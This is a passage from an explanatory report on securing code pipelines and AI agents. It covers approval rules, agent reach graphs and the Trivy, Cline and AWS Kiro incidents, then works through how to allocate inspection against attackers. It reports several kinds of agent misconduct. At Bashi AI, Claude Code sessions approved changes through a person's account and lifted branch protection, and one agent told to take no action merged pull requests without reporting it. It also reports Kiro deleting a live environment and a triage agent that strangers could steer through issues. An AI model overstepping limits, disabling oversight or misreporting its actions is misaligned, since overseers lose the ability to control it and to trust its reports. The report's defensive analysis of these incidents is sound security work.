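BoostSecurity's example runs with the project's own permissions even when an outsider has opened the pull request. zizmor's example avoids that setting, and its manual cites GitHub's advice not to use it for automatic merging. zizmor's version seems better to copy because a mistake in the conditions would give an outsider less power.

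The creator's name on a pull request identifies only the account that opened it. A person with write access can add commits to a Dependabot branch afterwards, so BoostSecurity recommends a tool that reports whether a user has edited the pull request.

At the imaginary company, the merge rule could require that the bot created the pull request, that the branch is in the company's repository and that every commit has a valid signature from the bot. A request that fails any of these conditions would go to a person. If Gil and colleagues are right about how the tj-actions commit got in, a signature condition would have stopped the merge.

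### Agents behind people's accounts at Bashi AI

All of these rules assume that the bot has its own account. At Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, the AI agents had none and worked through staff accounts. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied the result. Manji is the company's technical lead and the person whose account the agents used most.

The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. To show that it controlled changes to its software, it planned to provide evidence that someone other than the author had approved each change. The engineering team was Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at the same time. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and approved them through Manji's account, and another handled merges.

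The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. GitHub's records supplied the accounts, times and revisions. To identify the process behind an action, Manji searched about 2,240 saved session files for commands that approved or merged a pull request, then matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. The session files begin on 14 September because Claude Code deletes them after about a month.

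Manji also recomputed the approval rule for every merge, instead of assuming that GitHub had enforced it. Let *h* be the last commit in a pull request and *t* the time of the merge. The merge passes only if both of these conditions hold:

- Before *t*, an account other than the author's approved *h* itself, and that approval still stood at the time of the merge.
- Of the required test's runs on *h* that started before *t*, the latest one succeeded and finished before *t*.

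An approval of an earlier commit fails the first condition. A test that started before the merge but finished after it fails the second. The check needed only about a thousand read-only queries to GitHub, so a company could run it on a schedule. The results below exclude pull requests from a dependency bot.

| Period in 2026 | Merges | Merges that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
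| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, 3 to 16 October | 273 | 267 |

In the last period, all 263 merges into the main branch passed. The six failures were on working branches that the rule did not cover.

For 71 of those 263 merges (27%), however, the only valid approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried markers of agent work. An agent had helped write the code and another agent had approved it, but GitHub recorded one colleague approving another's work. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached the version that customers use.

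Someone may still have looked at those 71 changes. Manji had made some of the decisions and let a session pass them on, but had left others to the sessions and kept no record of which. The other 192 merges had approvals from the engineers' accounts, but these may not be purely human either. One engineer reported that review agents read the code and drafted the reviews, which the engineer checked before posting. Farrag and Saber had already found from product documentation that an agent's approval can look like a person's. Manji's study adds a count from a company that intended to show such approvals to an auditor.

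The agents could also switch the rule off, because Manji's account had administrator rights. On 25 September one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, and that session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring it. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the requirement ten seconds later. From the next day, scripts suspended enforcement around individual merges under an emergency procedure the team had recorded.

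Most of this was deliberate policy, and Manji does not present it as agents rebelling against their instructions. But every change to the protection settings in the transcripts came from an agent session, and the same credential could both approve a change and remove the need for approval. In an earlier incident that is harder to excuse, on 19 August, an agent ordered to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team learned of it from a routine query, not from the agent's own report. Written orders were the main defence against such behaviour. Of 45 standing corrections that the team gave its agents, only three were fully backed by a technical mechanism.

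Manji studied one small company while serving as its technical lead. Manji also chose which incidents to record, manages the two engineers who answered the survey, and used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. The enforced period lasted two weeks. Transcripts existed only for sessions on Manji's machine, so nobody could check how the engineers' accounts had given their approvals. The 27% figure therefore doesn't indicate what other companies would find. The study does establish, with evidence that reflects badly on its author, that a repository can fully satisfy a two-person rule while its records don't show whether two people were involved.

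### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to give each agent its own account. Logs would then show whether the head of engineering or one of their agents took an action, and the company could withdraw an agent's access without locking out a person. Manji recommends this and cites another project that moved its agent to a separate GitHub identity in October 2026 after finding the same problem. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI had not yet given its agents their own accounts.

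Giving an agent a separate account does not stop it from approving code, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also allows an account to review them. A separate account also does not prove that the agent is the one using it. The tj-actions attacker worked through a bot's own account with a genuine token.

Signed commits deal with false author names. The signer uses a private key to create a signature that others can check, and a valid signature shows that someone with the key made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. A company has to enforce signing, because an "Unverified" label does nothing if nobody reads it. It also has to enforce it in the right place. If the malicious tj-actions commit was an orphan, a rule requiring signatures on the main branch would not have covered it.

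Signatures don't confirm who made a commit once an attacker controls the signer's account. Cybersecurity Help describes a campaign in which attackers hijacked GitHub accounts, including one belonging to Top.gg, a site that lists bots for the chat service Discord, and added malicious code through verified commits. An AI agent working on a developer's machine with the developer's key can likewise produce validly signed commits in the developer's name.

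Neither remedy shows who made the decision. To establish that, the company needs approvals that only people can give. Manji suggests using a code-owners file, which GitHub uses to identify who is responsible for which code, to list the people whose approval counts, and requiring approval from one of them. Agents could still comment, review and merge, but their approvals would not satisfy the rule. Only people could change the protection settings. The arrangement fails if an agent can use a listed person's login, so approval credentials must be kept where no agent can reach them. An agent's note that its manager agreed is not independent evidence, because the agent wrote it.

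Manji had not tested this arrangement. GitHub can confirm that a person pressed the button, but no setting can confirm that the person read the code. The two engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data, and had added little when they only read the code. A company should therefore decide what an approval means. It should also tell reviewers not to attach conditions to approvals, because GitHub counts a conditional approval as a full one. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fixed a misleading figure, and both were merged without the fix.

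An approval should also apply to one exact revision. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a string calculated from its contents, so different commits have different hashes. On branches with the right protection, GitHub cancels an approval when somebody adds a new commit. During the last three weeks of the Bashi AI study, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests. In 29 of those cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main one. One engineer described approving an unchanged pull request again as "close to zero effort", which is convenient but could lead engineers to approve without thinking.

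Outside the protected branches, approvals at Bashi AI were not tied to a specific revision of the code. On 14 October an agent merged a chain of seven pull requests into one another in 58 seconds. An engineer had approved all of them, but each merge changed the next pull request. The agent merged six of them on approvals of outdated code, before the required test had started. The combined change got a new approval and passed a test before it entered the main branch. A company that wants evidence for every step would have to protect its working branches as well.

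The same principle applies to outside code. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026), a study of 328.4 million repositories, found that tags regularly move or disappear, and that many moves change the code a tag refers to. The archived copies it used don't always show whether a change was routine maintenance or an attack. The study recommends recording the hash along with the tag's name. Since August 2025, GitHub has let project owners lock the tags of their releases, but the option is off by default.

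A project that had pinned tj-actions/changed-files to the hash of a clean version would have kept using that version after the tags moved. It would have lost that protection if it let Renovate update the hash automatically, so someone still has to review the code behind each new hash.

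## Measuring and limiting what a routine role can reach

A company may know that its triage agent made a change without knowing what else the agent could have changed. An agent's reach is everything it could read, change or trigger, directly or through other systems. The permissions on its account show only what it can reach directly. The rest depends on what other programs do with the files, messages and keys it can access.

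### Drawing a reach graph

To find what a role can reach indirectly, a team can draw a graph with a node for every identity, secret, shared store and system. An arrow runs from one node to another if someone who controlled the first could use it to read, change or trigger the second.

Suppose a release job runs files from a shared folder. Anyone who can change the folder can change what the job runs, so the graph needs an arrow from the folder to the job as well as one from the job to the folder. The first arrow is easy to draw the wrong way round, because the job reads the folder and an arrow from a program to what it reads seems natural.

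Let *a* be the agent and R₀ the set that contains only *a*. Each step forms Rₖ₊₁ by adding to Rₖ every node that an arrow from a node in Rₖ points to. The process stops when a step adds nothing, and the agent's reach is every node in the final set except *a*.

The result is an upper limit, because some arrows give the agent no further access. An agent that can start a job may have no influence over what the job does. Reading a key gives an agent access to everything the key opens, but reading a customer's address gives it only the address. It is still safer to follow every arrow first and cross out the harmless routes afterwards, because someone then has to look at each one.

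### The triage agent's reach

At the imaginary company, the triage agent's job description covers sorting issues and opening pull requests for small bugs. Suppose the agent runs as a CI job on the main branch so that it can try out its fixes. CI also keeps a build cache of downloaded packages so that each job doesn't have to fetch them again.

| Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|
| Agent → issues | The agent labels and closes them |
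| Agent → pull requests | The agent proposes fixes |
| Agent → build cache | Any CI job on the main branch can write there |
| Pull requests → test job | Tests start automatically and run the proposed code |
| Test job → test database | Tests need data, and last year someone copied in real customer records |
| Build cache → nightly release job | The job uses the cached packages |
| Nightly release job → deployment key | The job needs the key to install each new version |
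| Deployment key → production servers | The key allows installation on the servers that customers use |
| Production servers → customer database | The company's software reads and writes customer records |

The first step adds the issues, the pull requests and the build cache. The second adds the test job and the release job, and the third adds the test database and the deployment key. The fourth adds the production servers, and the fifth adds the customer database. The agent can reach nine nodes, but its job description mentions only two. Its account has no permission on the customer database, so an access review of that database would not list the agent.

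The team could add a dashed arrow from pull requests to the release job, because an engineer must approve a fix before the company releases it. The route through the cache bypasses that approval.

Arrows into the agent matter too, because a stranger who files an issue that misleads the agent may reach all nine nodes. A company with hundreds of agents can save time by following the arrows backwards from the customer database to find every identity that could reach it.

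Deleting the arrow from the cache to the release job cuts the agent's reach from nine nodes to five. Which nodes are removed matters more than how many, and these four include the production servers and the customer database. The agent can still reach the test database, so the company should also replace the real records in it with invented ones.

### Trivy

Trivy is a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known security flaws. Building and publishing the scanner takes more than read access, and a service account called aqua-bot did much of that work. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) reports that at least 33 workflows, the files that tell GitHub which automated jobs to run, used the account's token. BoostSecurity concluded from an attacker's later actions that the token could write to several repositories, publish releases and delete discussions.

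Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says that attackers obtained a privileged token in late February 2026 through a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation. According to BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026), a security tool had identified the flaw months earlier, but no one had patched it. Trivy's team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced some credentials, but not all.

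On 19 March the attacker used credentials that still worked, and the aqua-bot account triggered the release of a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs the scanner in other projects' CI, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs it. The figure of 76 comes from Aqua, which gives 75 later in the same account, while BoostSecurity reported 75 of 76. The altered Action copied credentials and then ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected.

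BoostSecurity counted more than 10,000 workflows that referred to trivy-action. Pinning it to a clean hash did not protect every project. According to the maintainers' advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026), versions of trivy-action from before 9 April 2025 fetched setup-trivy without pinning it. A project that had pinned one of those versions could still run malicious code through this dependency, which its own files did not show.

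The European Commission was among the victims. CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, reported that an attacker used the Trivy compromise to obtain a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts with Amazon Web Services (AWS). That key gave control over other AWS accounts, and the breach may have affected data about at least 29 other EU bodies. According to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026), investigators inferred the link to Trivy from the date, the misuse of cloud credentials and the Commission's use of a compromised version. This evidence is good but circumstantial.

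Accounts differ on why the first clean-up failed. BoostSecurity guessed on 20 March that nobody had replaced aqua-bot's token. The maintainers, who are better placed to know, say they did replace credentials, but over a few days, so the attacker could have used an old token to read the new ones. They have not confirmed that this happened. Robert (2026), in a series of blog posts about the attack, points out that Aqua has not said how many credentials it missed or why.

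The attacker returned on 22 March, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

The token was valid, so checking it would not have exposed the attacker. BoostSecurity says its behaviour monitoring instead flagged aqua-bot on 19 March because the account was deleting tags and publishing releases in rapid succession, which was unusual for that automation.

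### Cline

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with millions of users. In December 2025 its developers added an AI agent to triage GitHub issues. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the agent had modest permissions on GitHub, where it could read the repository and write to issues. But it could also run commands on the machine that hosted it, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

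The triage agent shared a build cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the problem, described it in *Clinejection* (2026). GitHub gives workflows access to the cache even if they never use it, so a team that listed only what the triage workflow used would have missed the connection.

The nightly job held publishing tokens that could also release the main product, although they seemed separate from the main product's own tokens. Two of the marketplaces that distribute Cline tie a token to a publisher, not to a single product. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, Cline published the nightly and main versions under the same package name. An agent that sorted bug reports was therefore a few steps away from the software on millions of developers' machines.

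Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, got no substantive reply, and published the details on 9 February. Within 30 minutes Cline had removed the agent and begun replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February somebody used the token it should have deleted to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent.

The release stayed up for about eight hours, and *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) estimates that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. Cline describes OpenClaw as benign, but Likhith, who works for StepSecurity, considers it dangerous because it runs in the background with broad access to the machine. An attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

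Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker obtained the token. The most obvious route is through the triage agent. A newsletter post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls that route confirmed because someone filed an issue on 28 January that matched Khan's demonstration. Khan also noticed suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, but was unsure how the intruder had got in. The dates are consistent with that route, but they don't show that the person who filed the issue took the token.

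StepSecurity flagged the Cline release 14 minutes after it appeared. Someone had published it manually from a user account, without the signed record that links Cline's usual releases to the pipeline that built them.

### The AWS outage

In December 2025 an AWS service was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which the service ran (summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*). AWS treated the agent as an extension of its operator and gave it the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally have required.

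Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the disruption as extremely limited. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

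The newspaper reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon said the claim that this outage affected AWS was false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

Both accounts of the December outage describe an agent that could do more than its task required. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved but called this a coincidence, so the accounts disagree about whether it matters that an agent held the permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But an engineer asked for a repair would probably hesitate before deleting a live system, and the agent reportedly judged deletion the best option. One incident can't show whether agents make this choice more often than people do, and Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

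### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A narrow credential works only for the job that needs it. If each Trivy workflow had held its own token, limited to one repository, the theft in February would probably have exposed one project instead of several. A narrower role would also have kept Kiro from deleting the environment. But 33 workflows might then need 33 tokens, which somebody has to issue, track and replace.

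Some services do not offer narrow tokens. Khan suggested that Cline publish its nightly version under a separate publisher and package name, with credentials that work only there. That would have protected the main product, but nightly users would have had to switch packages.

Locking finished releases also limits what a token can do, because its holder can no longer alter them. The only trivy-action tag the attacker didn't alter, 0.35.0, belonged to a release locked through a GitHub setting the maintainers had switched on two weeks earlier. Aqua says in one place that the lock protected the tag, and in another that the attacker left it alone because it already pointed to the commit on which the malicious versions were based. Locking made the clean-up harder, since GitHub came to treat the attacker's altered tags as locked too, and the maintainers had to publish the clean versions under new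 names.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen credential works. Under the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard, a CI system can issue a signed statement identifying a job, which the job exchanges for a short-lived credential. Cline deleted the wrong token, and the exposed one was still usable at least eight days after its exposure. A token that expired within an hour would have stopped working by then despite that mistake.

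Credential expiry offers less protection against a fast attacker. CERT-EU dates both the theft of the Commission's key and the first attempt to exploit it to 19 March, so a key that expired after a day might not have helped. Malicious code inside a running job can also use the job's credential before it expires.

The company must also disable the old process when it adopts a safer one. Cline's old publishing token still worked when the attack happened. According to Endor Labs, a security company, the attacker apparently used this long-lived token to bypass a safer publishing process that Cline had already set up. But Cline's advisory on GitHub, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), says publishing "now uses OIDC", which reads more like a change made after the attack.

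Short-lived credentials take time to set up, and jobs stop if the service that issues them fails. Switching to them can also move an agent outside an existing sign-in policy, as happens with Azure's managed identities.

### Separate storage

A job that can publish software should not run files from a store that a less trusted job can write to. "Less trusted" means more open to outside influence, whatever the job is called. Under this rule, Cline's nightly job would not have used the cache that the triage agent could change. If the attacker did come through the triage agent, the rule would have stopped the theft.

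Cline has since removed caching from the workflows that handle its publishing credentials. Khan estimated that this adds a few minutes of build time, which is trivial for a job that runs overnight. The same rule applies to shared folders, message queues and any other place where one job leaves something for another to run.

Aqua went further with its commercial products, which share no repositories, pipelines or secrets with the open-source project. Aqua reports that the malicious version of Trivy never entered them. Robert notes that Aqua has published no outside audit of this separation. Keeping the products separate also takes much more work than giving up a cache, because Aqua has to maintain two sets of pipelines.

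### A second approval for destructive actions

The AWS outage is the clearest case for requiring a second person to approve deletions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

Kiro's confirmation step is not an adequate substitute for a second approver. AWS said in a statement quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026) that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take. The person who answers Kiro's request may be the one who assigned the task and wants it finished. The second approver should be somebody else, and the system that carries out the deletion should enforce this requirement so that the agent cannot switch it off, as agents at Bashi AI could.

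An approval also has to cover every route to the action. Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the npm token could publish without that approval. On a reach graph, the approval belongs on an arrow that every path to the action uses.

The rule causes delay, which matters most when an engineer is trying to fix an outage at night. A company can limit the rule to actions that are hard to undo, such as destroying backups. It can also make more actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted data for a week, which uses storage instead of people's time.

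### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a change reaches a small group first and everyone else after a wait. Cline used a version of this when it moved its extension's 11 million users to new software.

Customers can also delay new releases themselves. Cline's malicious release was up for about eight hours, and the malicious Trivy releases were up for between three and ten. StepSecurity sells a check that blocks new npm packages for two days by default, which is longer than Cline's release was up. The same wait applied to Trivy would have outlasted its malicious releases. These cases fit Likhith's claim that most such attacks come to light within 24 hours, but Likhith gives no data and has a product to sell.

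Automatic updates usually happen much faster. BoostSecurity reports that a bot proposed the malicious Trivy version to Homebrew, a service that distributes software for Macs and Linux, and that the change went live about 90 minutes later without human review. Trivy's maintainers say Homebrew's official copy was safe because Homebrew built it from source, but BoostSecurity says it contained the backdoor, in an early report it had not fully checked.

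Waiting would not have helped projects that used the altered trivy-action tags, because those were old version numbers pointing to new code. Waiting also holds up urgent security fixes, so someone needs the authority to waive the delay. If every customer waits, there are no early users to discover problems, so the method relies on monitors such as the one that caught Cline's release.

For an agent like Kiro, staging would mean making the change in a copy of the environment first. An engineer could then have seen the deletion before it affected customers, though this would require running a second environment.

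### Complete credential rotation

Rotation means replacing a credential and revoking the old one. Both Trivy and Cline attempted it after learning of a problem, and in both cases a credential that should have been revoked made the later attack possible. Robert argues that a botched rotation is worse than none, because it gave people 18 days of false assurance about Trivy. That seems too strong, since each revoked credential leaves the attacker with fewer to use, and the damage comes from assuming the rotation is complete.

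To find which secrets to replace, the team starts at the compromised node in the reach graph, follows every arrow and lists each secret it finds. It should first cut off the attacker's access, then revoke all the old credentials together, and only then issue new ones. This order mattered in Trivy's case if its maintainers are right that an old token gave access to their new secrets.

The team should then try each old credential and confirm that the service refuses it. Cline checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed token. Testing that token would have revealed the mistake eight days before somebody else used it.

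Revoking all credentials at once stops every job that depends on them. Trivy maintainer itaysk (2026) wrote in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* that the project resumed normal operation only gradually after its full reset. A company can shorten the interruption by keeping a list of which jobs use which credential, and rehearsing the process once a year would show whether the list is right.

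### Whether tight permissions break automation

Engineers often object that tight permissions break automation, which is sometimes true. When Trivy's maintainers removed compromised versions of setup-trivy, they broke other projects' pipelines that relied on those versions. In *Trivy Security Incident* (2026), the Apache Software Foundation told its open-source projects that it was disabling Trivy Actions it had previously allowed, and that some builds might fail.

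Those failures happened in an emergency, when nobody had time to test the changes. A company that tightens permissions on its own schedule can record which ones an agent uses over several months, including those needed for rare tasks such as renewing a yearly certificate. It can then log what a stricter rule would refuse, and resolve any unexpected refusals before enforcing the rule. Before tightening a backup job's permissions, it should also set an alert for failed runs, which could otherwise go unnoticed.

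Past use is a poorer guide to the permissions AI agents need, so the company can start with those the job description requires and have a person review each refused request. Some refusals will block legitimate needs that nobody foresaw, and the company can grant those permissions one at a time. If an agent needs a broad permission that the company cannot divide, that permission belongs in the exemption register.

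The triage agent at the imaginary company needs to read and label issues, open pull requests and run tests, but not to write to the release job's cache or read real customer records. Giving it a separate cache adds a little build time, and filling the test database with invented records might take an engineer a few days. After both changes, the only route in the graph from the agent to the customer database runs through a pull request that an engineer has approved, so inspection can concentrate on those pull requests.

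## Deciding how much inspection each role gets

After the imaginary company has limited what its agents can reach, they still take more actions than its reviewers can inspect. Suppose its bots take 900 actions a day, its people take 100, and its reviewers can inspect 100 in total. The company must choose each role's coverage, which is the share of that role's actions that reviewers inspect. Reviewing every human action and no bot actions would use all of the reviewers' time, and there are good arguments for something close to that.

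### The case for checking routine roles less

The share of a monitor's alerts that are false depends heavily on the base rate, the fraction of actions of a given kind that are harmful. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) derives this relationship from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Let H mean that an action is harmful and A that the monitor raises an alert. The share of alerts that are real is

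P(H | A) = P(H) × P(A | H) ÷ [P(H) × P(A | H) + P(not H) × P(A | not H)]

Here P(A | H) is the detection rate and P(A | not H) is the false-alarm rate, the chance that a harmless action sets off an alert. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, the monitor detects 90% of harmful actions, and it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. Then

P(H | A) = 0.00001 × 0.9 ÷ (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.009

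So about 0.9% of alerts are real. At 1,000 actions a day, the company would get roughly one false alarm a day and one real alert every 111 days.

Detecting more of the harmful actions barely raises the share of alerts that are real. With 100% detection, it rises only to 1%. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% instead, it rises to about 8%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the main limit on how useful an intrusion detector can be. In Axelsson's example, a small installation produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

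Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring such alerts, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. This is plausible, but the evidence came from operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Axelsson also assumed the base rates rather than measuring them.

The same arithmetic supports inspecting routine roles less. If harmful actions are ten times rarer among bots, at one in a million, only 0.09% of alerts about bots are real. An analyst would then find about ten times as many harmful actions in a hundred alerts about people as in a hundred alerts about bots. Silencing the bots' alerts would also remove most of the false alarms, since bots take 90% of the actions.

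A good track record is another reason to check an agent less. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose letting agents earn lighter oversight through reputation, which they define as the verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Under this "graduated authority", agents with little trust face mandatory oversight and limits on the value of their transactions, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. The system would automatically withdraw an agent's access if its reputation suddenly fell. They also note that one person can supervise only so many agents before tiring and making mistakes, so time saved on a reliable agent can go to the others.

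This is a better basis for trust than a job title, because each agent has to supply evidence. But Tomašev and colleagues do not test the framework they describe, and they point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A routine agent's reputation can be inflated in the same way, since simple tasks make up most of its job. For example, a thousand correct version changes are weak evidence of how a dependency-update bot would handle a package it has never seen.

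A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose an agent has run n times without causing harm, and each run has the same independent chance of harm. That chance could still be as high as about 3/n, because an agent with that rate would have a clean record about 5% of the time. Three years of nightly backups is 1,095 runs, so a clean record over that period doesn't rule out an average of one harmful run a year. This estimate also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm.

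### When an attacker can choose the role

These arguments treat the base rate as a fixed property of the role. That is reasonable for mistakes, because a bug in a backup script does not depend on how closely the company watches it. But an attacker who wants the customer database could steal either an engineer's password or the backup job's key, and would prefer whichever account the company watches less. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), a study of database auditing, assumes that potential violators respond to an audit policy by weighing the possible gain against the likelihood and consequences of detection. Past rates then describe how attackers behaved under the old policy. If the company stops reviewing bots because they have caused no trouble, it gives attackers a reason to use them.

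A simple inspection game shows how much this matters. An attacker who knows the coverage of each role, but not which actions the reviewers will pick, takes one harmful action among the day's 1,000, acting as either a bot or a person. The game assumes that every review is perfect and happens in time to prevent the damage, although real reviewers fall short of this.

Let b be the coverage of bots and h the coverage of people. With 100 reviews to divide,

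900b + 100h = 100

A successful attack through a person's account does damage of 1, and one through a bot's account does damage of d. The attacker chooses the role with the higher expected damage, so the company's worst-case expected loss is

L = max[d(1 − b), 1 − h]

If both roles can do equal damage, d = 1. When the company reviews only people, the attacker uses a bot and L = 1.00, so the 100 reviews achieve nothing. Covering 10% of each role gives L = 0.90. No other split gives a lower L, because raising one role's coverage lowers the other's, and the attacker switches to the less protected role.

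Now suppose the company has limited the bots' reach, so that d = 0.5. Reviewing only people gives L = 0.50. The best split leaves the attacker with nothing to gain from preferring either role:

0.5(1 − b) = 1 − h

Combining this with the limit on reviews gives b = 1/19 and h = 10/19, or about 5% of bot actions and 53% of human ones. That is about 47 reviews of bots and 53 of people, and it gives L = 0.47.

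| Damage by a bot | Policy | Bot coverage | Human coverage | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People only | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | Even | 10% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | People only | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Even | 10% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | Best split | 5% | 53% | 0.47 |

When bots can do only half as much damage as people, inspecting them less is clearly defensible, since inspecting both equally has nearly twice the worst-case loss of the best split. The justification is the bots' limited reach, since the equations don't include their good record. Limiting reach also helped more than adjusting how reviews were split. Halving the damage bots could do cut the lowest achievable loss from 0.90 to 0.47, while moving from people-only reviews to the best split reduced the loss by only 0.03.

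Reviewing no bots can be the right choice. If the company had time for only 40 reviews and spent them all on people, an attacker could expect 0.60 from using a person's account, compared with 0.50 from a bot's. Moving any of those reviews to bots would raise the worst case above 0.60.

The answer reverses if bots can do twice as much damage as people, which is realistic for a backup job that can read and delete everything. All 100 reviews should then go to bots, and the worst-case loss would still be 1.78. Reviewing one action in nine is poor protection against an agent with that much access, so the company would do better to reduce its access first.

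The discount depends on a sound estimate of the damage, and a job title is a poor guide to it, as Cline's triage agent showed. Suppose the company believes its bots can do damage of 0.5 when the true figure is 1. The split of 5% coverage for bots and 53% for people then gives a loss of 0.95, slightly worse than even coverage (0.90) but better than reviewing only people (1.00). Keeping some coverage of bots therefore protects against a wrong estimate with little sacrifice.

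The game also treats both roles as equally easy to take over. If one is harder, the company can multiply the damage that role could do by the chance that an attempt to take it over succeeds.

### Fixed odds and the square-root rule

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) considers how airport screeners should search for one offender when they know each person's probability of being that offender. Press showed that screening people in proportion to that probability is no more efficient than screening at random.

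Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, set out the assumptions and a short proof. Exactly one of N people is the offender, and person i is the offender with a known probability pᵢ. Each check selects someone at random, choosing person i with probability qᵢ. Nobody records who has already had a check, so the same person can come up again. If person i is the offender, finding them takes 1/qᵢ checks on average. Averaging over everyone who might be the offender gives the expected number of checks:

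p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N

If screeners check people in proportion to their probabilities (qᵢ = pᵢ), every term is 1 and the total is N. The total is also N if they check everyone equally (qᵢ = 1/N). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the total is smallest when each qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Proportional screening does badly because screeners keep rechecking the people most likely to offend after they have passed. *Researcher proposes statistical method to enhance airport secondary security screenings* (2009), a University of Texas summary, gives the example that if a group's members are 16 times as likely to offend, screeners should check them only four times as often.

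The square-root rule can also apply to accounts. Suppose a company has 900 bot accounts and 100 human ones, an attacker controls one account, and each human account is 16 times as likely as each bot account to be the compromised one. Uniform or proportional sampling would take 1,000 checks on average to find it, and square-root sampling would take 676. Reviewers who keep a list and check each account once, starting with the human accounts, would need only about 230. Most companies can keep such a list, so they need the square-root rule less than an airport does.

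Hoogstrate and Klaassen also found that people who often come to inspectors' attention, such as frequent flyers, should face a lower chance of inspection each time. The same reasoning supports inspecting busy bots at a lower rate, because a bot that acts hundreds of times a day will get plenty of reviews even if reviewers inspect only a small share of its actions. This works for finding an account that keeps misbehaving, but not for stopping a single action that does all the harm.

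*Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (Meng, 2012) made a similar objection to Press's method. A terrorist needs to board only one flight, so airports should minimise the chance that the terrorist escapes screening, not the average number of checks. In Meng's example, an airport can check 220 of 880 passengers. The terrorist escapes 75% of the time under uniform sampling and 33.75% under the square-root rule, but only 15% if screeners check the 220 passengers most likely to be terrorists. But Meng found that the best policy approaches uniform sampling when screeners have many chances to catch the same offender.

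For a one-off attack with fixed probabilities, all the reviews should go to the most likely suspects. If people have the worse record at the imaginary company, it would review only people, a policy that achieved nothing in the game with equal damage. Both results are mathematically sound, but Press and Meng assume that each person's probability stays the same whatever the screeners do. Meng acknowledged that terrorists might exploit any non-uniform strategy. Fixed probabilities are a reasonable assumption for a faulty script or an account that an attacker has already taken over, but not for an attacker who is still choosing an account.

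### Audit games

In an audit game, the offender chooses a target after learning the inspection policy. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records improperly. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each target and to a level of punishment, and the employee, knowing both, picks the most rewarding violation. The researchers assumed this knowledge because a good audit policy should work even if everyone knows it, just as a good encryption method does.

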